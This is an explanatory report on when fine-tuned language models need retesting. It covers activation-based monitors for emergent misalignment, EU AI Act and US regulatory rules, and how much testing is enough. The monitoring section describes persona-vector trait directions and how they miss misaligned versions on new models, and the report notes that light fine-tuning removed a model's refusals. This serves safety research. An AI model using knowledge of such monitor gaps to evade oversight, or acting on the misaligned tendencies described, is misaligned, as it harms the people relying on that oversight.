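Reviewing live use has limits. Claims conversations contain addresses, bank details and sometimes medical histories, so the insurer has to restrict who reads them and remove what reviewers don't need. Removing too much can make it impossible to tell whether a reply was right. Reviewers also find an error only after a customer has received it, and some errors take months to emerge. A customer wrongly told in March that she has flood cover may give the reply a thumbs-up and not discover the error until November. Live questions also don't come with correct answers, so for a new kind of question, a reviewer may have to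 ask a policy specialist whether the assistant was wrong.

### Reading the model's activations

A company that runs its own model can also look for changes inside it. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers introduced persona vectors in 2025 to connect activations to traits such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector as a difference between two averages, like the refusal direction that Chhabra and colleagues used in their repair.

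Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used a similar method to follow seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, acceptance of correction, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, the method works as follows:

1. Write five system prompts that encourage the trait and five that discourage it.
2. Give the base model each prompt with the same 30 questions, and record the activations in one layer just before it replies. This produces 150 lists of numbers for each side.
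3. Average each side, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to a length of 1. This is the trait's direction, d.
4. During fine-tuning, regularly give the model 115 neutral prompts and average its activations. The movement along the trait is

Δs = (h_now − h_base) · d

Here h_now and h_base are the average activations of the current model and the base model. For example, if a model had two activations instead of thousands, the averages in step 3 might be (5, 2) with harmlessness encouraged and (2, −2) with it discouraged. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so d is (0.6, 0.8). If fine-tuning moves the model's average on neutral prompts from (4, 1) to (3, 0), then Δs is −0.6 − 0.8, or −1.4, which means the model has moved away from harmlessness.

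Nghiem and colleagues then trained a statistical model on earlier fine-tuning runs to predict the rate of misaligned answers from all seven movements. It raised an alarm when the predicted rate exceeded 6%. They tested it on three new datasets and four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Of the 468 saved versions they checked, 217 had an actual rate above 6%.

| What the monitor used | Dangerous versions missed | False alarms on safe versions |
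|---|---|---|
| All seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector, for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total movement, in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The seven-trait monitor clearly did best, although the 468 versions tested came from only 36 training runs and so are weaker evidence than 468 independently trained models would be. In 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before misaligned answers passed 6% in only four, at the same check in 16, and later in four. Its main benefit is that each check takes little compute, so engineers can run the more compute-heavy behavioural tests only after an alarm.

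Harmless training also moves activations, so the insurer would need a harmless fine-tune for comparison. Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and separately on safe answers to the same questions. In Llama, training on the safe answers moved the activations 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones. Yet the four models gave misaligned answers at most 0.46% of the time after safe training, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after dangerous training. An engineer who saw only the size of the movement could easily have mistaken the safely trained Llama for a dangerous one.

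The method also requires access to the weights, because someone has to run the model and record its activations. A monitor built for one model may fail on another. On a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, the monitor missed every dangerous version until the researchers recalibrated it on that model, and it still missed 16.4% afterward. The monitor also failed when the starting model was already misaligned. Calibration requires some deliberately harmful training runs, which few insurers would have the staff to carry out.

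A simpler comparison might still be useful, although nobody has tested it on claims letters. The insurer could train one adapter on its old letters and another on replies to the same messages, with those replies checked by senior handlers. If the old letters were accurate but routinely dismissive, both adapters might pass all 400 cases. If the first adapter moved the model much further away from helpfulness than the second did, the insurer would have a reason to check that adapter's replies on other subjects before customers saw them.

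## When does the law require a changed model to be tested again?

As of December 2026, few rules explicitly require a company to retest a language model after changing it. The European Union has adopted such a requirement for some systems, but it won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. US bank supervisors' advice on retesting doesn't cover generative AI. US rules for medical devices are the most developed, because a manufacturer can agree on its tests with the regulator before it changes anything.

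### Fine-tuning and the EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "providers", meaning anyone who develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name. If the insurer sells policies in Ireland and runs the claims assistant under its own brand, it is probably the provider of an AI system. Fine-tuning could also make it the provider of a general-purpose model. It would then have to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

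The Act doesn't say how much fine-tuning turns a customer into a provider, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a criterion. According to the text reproduced by PPC Land (2025), a trade news site, a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission treats it as a sign of such an effect if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

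A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens and C counts single arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Suppose the insurer trains a LoRA adapter for a model with 8 billion weights, which its maker trained on 15 trillion tokens. The insurer has 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, including the policy passages, and goes through them three times.

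| | Tokens | Computation in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| A third of that, the threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| The insurer's adapter | 15 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ |

The threshold is about 330,000 times the computation the insurer used. Even if the insurer trained a new adapter every day, the total would take about nine centuries to reach the threshold. The formula somewhat overstates the computation, because LoRA skips calculating adjustments to the original weights. It skips little else, since every token still has to pass through the whole model.

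A company that doesn't know how much computation the original training took, and can't estimate it, uses a fixed figure of a third of 10²³ FLOP for most general-purpose models, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risk. Training the insurer's adapter took about 46,000 times less computation than the lower figure.

Continued pretraining can come much closer to the threshold. Thomson Reuters trained Qwen on 200 billion tokens, which would be more than a third of the original training only if Alibaba had used fewer than 600 billion. Leading models are trained on many trillions. But if Thomson Reuters had to use the fixed figure, the result would depend on the model's design. If the model used all 397 billion weights to process every token, the training would have taken about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, 14 times the lower figure. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each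 token, and if this one does too, the total could fall below that figure.

A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and training data, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the extra duties for such models, including evaluation and incident reporting. A company that fine-tunes through a hosted service may not count as the modifier, because the guidelines treat control of the weights as an important factor.

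The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so it is unlikely to act against a company well below the threshold.

The threshold is a poor guide to whether a model needs retesting. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning Llama on 100 ordinary examples removed most of its refusals, yet used a tiny fraction of the computation that would make anyone a provider. The Commission chose the threshold to identify when a change amounts to a new general-purpose model, and it probably does that reasonably well, but it was not meant to detect a loss of refusals.

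### High-risk systems and substantial modification

The Act's testing duties depend mainly on what a system is for. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, judging whether people can repay loans, and assessing risk or setting prices for life and health insurance. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products is also high-risk. An assistant that answers questions about home insurance claims is probably not high-risk.

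Suppose a health insurer fine-tunes a model to assess applicants. Before using it, the insurer must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The insurer must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that it did not foresee or plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

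The health insurer can therefore avoid some reassessments by planning ahead. If its first assessment describes quarterly retraining on new applications and sets limits on error rates for each age group, a retrained version that stays within those limits shouldn't count as a substantial modification. An unplanned move to a different base model that doubled the errors for older applicants very likely would count as one.

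Companies can also take on these duties by changing somebody else's system. datalawgy explains in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that a third party can become the provider by putting its name on a high-risk system, modifying it substantially, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the original provider must then help the new one by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

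The same amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026.

| Type of system | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A private company's system that is already in use on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. This gives the health insurer a reason to launch before December 2027 and then change as little as possible, even if a newer model would make fewer mistakes. But if the insurer rents its base model, the exemption may not last long, because the supplier will eventually retire the model and force a change.

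Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them for as long as they are in use, by collecting and analysing data on their performance. The amendments kept this duty but dropped a compulsory template for the monitoring plan, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template. If it publishes on that date, the first companies will have three months to apply the guidance.

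### Advice to US banks

US banks have had guidance on testing models since 2011. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other supervisors replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It describes three practices that would also suit a language model:

- Validation, which checks whether a model works as expected and where its limits are. Banks generally do this before first use. If an urgent need prevents it, they should restrict the model's use or watch it more closely.
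- Continuing monitoring, which checks whether a model still works as products, customers and markets change. If it doesn't, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it.
- "Effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough authority to get it changed.

The guidance sets no fixed interval for validation, because the timing depends partly on how often and how much a model changes. It also applies to models bought from vendors. Even if a vendor keeps its code and data secret, the bank should validate the model, monitor its results, and document and justify any customisation. A bank that followed this advice with a fine-tuned language model would test its own changes as well as the vendor's product.

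However, a footnote excludes generative AI and "agentic" AI as too new and fast-changing, and says only that a bank's own risk management should determine suitable controls. The guidance covers a conventional model that predicts loan defaults, but not a chatbot that explains the bank's decision to the customer. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, criticizes the guidance for leaving banks to work out many of the problems of AI themselves. In the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said the three supervisors planned to ask for comments on banks' use of generative AI.

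Even for conventional models, the guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

### Changes that a device maker plans in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, including some that are only software. If makers had to resubmit a device after every significant improvement, they might leave known faults in place to avoid the delay. Congress therefore allowed them to seek approval for changes in advance by submitting a plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan include the intended changes, the maker's methods for developing,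 testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then carry out the listed changes without a new submission for each one, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains.

Suppose software reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms and flags the patients who need urgent care. The maker's plan might contain the following (the numbers are invented for this example).

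| Part of the plan | What it might say |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the model twice a year on new messages from adult patients |
| Testing | On 2,000 messages kept out of training, the new version must flag at least 97% of urgent cases, and do no more than one point worse than the old version in any age group |
| Effects | More false alarms could delay other patients, so the new version may flag no more than 10% of non-urgent cases |

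A retrained version can go straight to hospitals if it flags 98% of urgent cases and meets the other limits, but not if it flags 96%, however much better it is in other ways. If the maker wants to cover children, the ordinary rules apply, and they may require a new submission.

The insurer's release rules can similarly set a pass mark for each category and specify in advance what would stop a release. The main difference is that nobody outside the insurer has to approve the rules or check that it follows them. If a new version passes 58 of the 60 requests for legal advice instead of the required 59, a manager with a deadline can lower the mark. The insurer could make this harder by requiring its compliance team to approve the marks before training starts and to approve any exception.

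The rules differ in how far they bind a company.

| Rule | Legal force | What leads to new tests |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding once the dates above arrive | A substantial modification, or problems found in monitoring |
| Commission's threshold for modifiers | Not binding, but guides enforcement | Nothing directly; it decides who has a model provider's duties |
| US bank guidance | Advice only, and excludes generative AI | Changes to the model or its use, or worse results |
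| FDA change control plan | Guidance recommends the contents; the approved plan limits which changes can skip a new submission | Every change listed in the plan |
| Insurer's release rules | Whatever the insurer decides, unless a contract says more | Any change the insurer has listed |

### When a supplier changes the model

None of these rules fully settles who must retest when a supplier changes a model that a customer has built on. Suppose the health insurer's supplier tightens its filters, and the system starts to reject more applicants who mention a past illness. The supplier has tested the filters in general but knows nothing about the insurer's applicants, and the insurer, which could test the effect on them, doesn't know that anything has changed.

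Under the AI Act, the health insurer is responsible for its system, so it would probably have to reassess the system if the change amounted to a substantial modification. But the Act also makes a third party the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, and read literally, that could include the supplier. This would be surprising, since the supplier may not know how its customers use its model, and a court might well reject that reading. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, said in June that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on how responsibilities divide between suppliers and customers.

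The Act gives the health insurer some help. The maker of a general-purpose model must keep its documentation up to date and share some of it with companies that build on the model. A company with a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its model supplier about information, technical access and other assistance, and the 2026 amendments allowed fines for breaking this rule. But the rule doesn't specifically require notice of every change, so the health insurer would need to ask for that in the contract. A small customer may have little power to get it. The notice that suppliers promise before retiring a model doesn't cover a new filter.

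The US rules put more of the burden on the company that uses or sells the final product. Banks are supposed to monitor vendors' models themselves, and device makers remain responsible for the parts they buy. A device maker can list its own retraining in a change control plan, but it can hardly list changes that its supplier hasn't announced. The device maker would be safer running an open-weight model on its own servers or getting a contractual promise that the model won't change without notice.

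### How much testing is enough

The rules also give little detail on how much testing is enough. The bank guidance recommends more rigour where a model is complex or important, and the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The EU standards that should make such terms more precise are late, which is one reason for the new dates. An FDA plan contains specific tests, but the maker proposes them for one device, so they don't establish how much testing is enough for other companies.

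This allows tests that seem thorough but are too small to detect important changes. The insurer's 400 cases would usually miss a small decline, and they are far too few to detect an increase in rare faults such as false promises of cover. In either situation, a company could truthfully report that it had retested the model and found no significant change. Regulators could require companies to state the smallest change their tests would probably detect, which would show the tests' limits without setting one sample size for everybody.

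### Stricter duties and small companies

The case for stricter duties starts with evidence that modest fine-tuning can greatly change a model's safety, and that tests of the base model don't reliably predict the result, as Khan and colleagues found across 100 models. Customers can't protect themselves, because they can't see whether a company has retested its assistant or which model it uses. A company also bears only part of the losses its mistakes cause. If the claims assistant wrongly tells a family that they have flood cover, the family may lose far more than the insurer saved by skipping a test.

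The case against strict retesting rules is that much of the cost of testing is fixed. If a company needs 4,000 replies to detect a rare fault and a reviewer spends two minutes on each, checking one new version takes about 133 hours. A large insurer can spread that cost over a million customers, but a firm of ten people that has fine-tuned a model to sort its post can't. The European Union notes in its amendments that most EU companies are small or medium-sized and that compliance has proved more burdensome than expected. Strict rules could lead small firms to give up fine-tuning, or to make their customers less safe by keeping a faulty version to avoid another round of tests.

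Much of this conflict would disappear if the duties depended on the harm a system can do instead of on whether somebody has fine-tuned it. A firm that uses a model to sort its post would have almost nothing to do, while a health insurer would have to test thoroughly even if it had changed only a prompt. The AI Act's high-risk rules mostly take this approach, but they use a list of uses that leaves out some systems whose mistakes can do harm, such as the home insurer's assistant, which could mislead thousands of flooded customers.

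Requiring suppliers to announce changes to their models, including changes to filters and default settings, looks like the improvement that would take the least work. A supplier would write one notice for all its customers, who now must each detect changes themselves or miss them. Small companies would benefit most, since they are the least able to run daily tests or negotiate their own contracts. A supplier may need to fix a security fault before announcing the change, but could send the notice afterwards.
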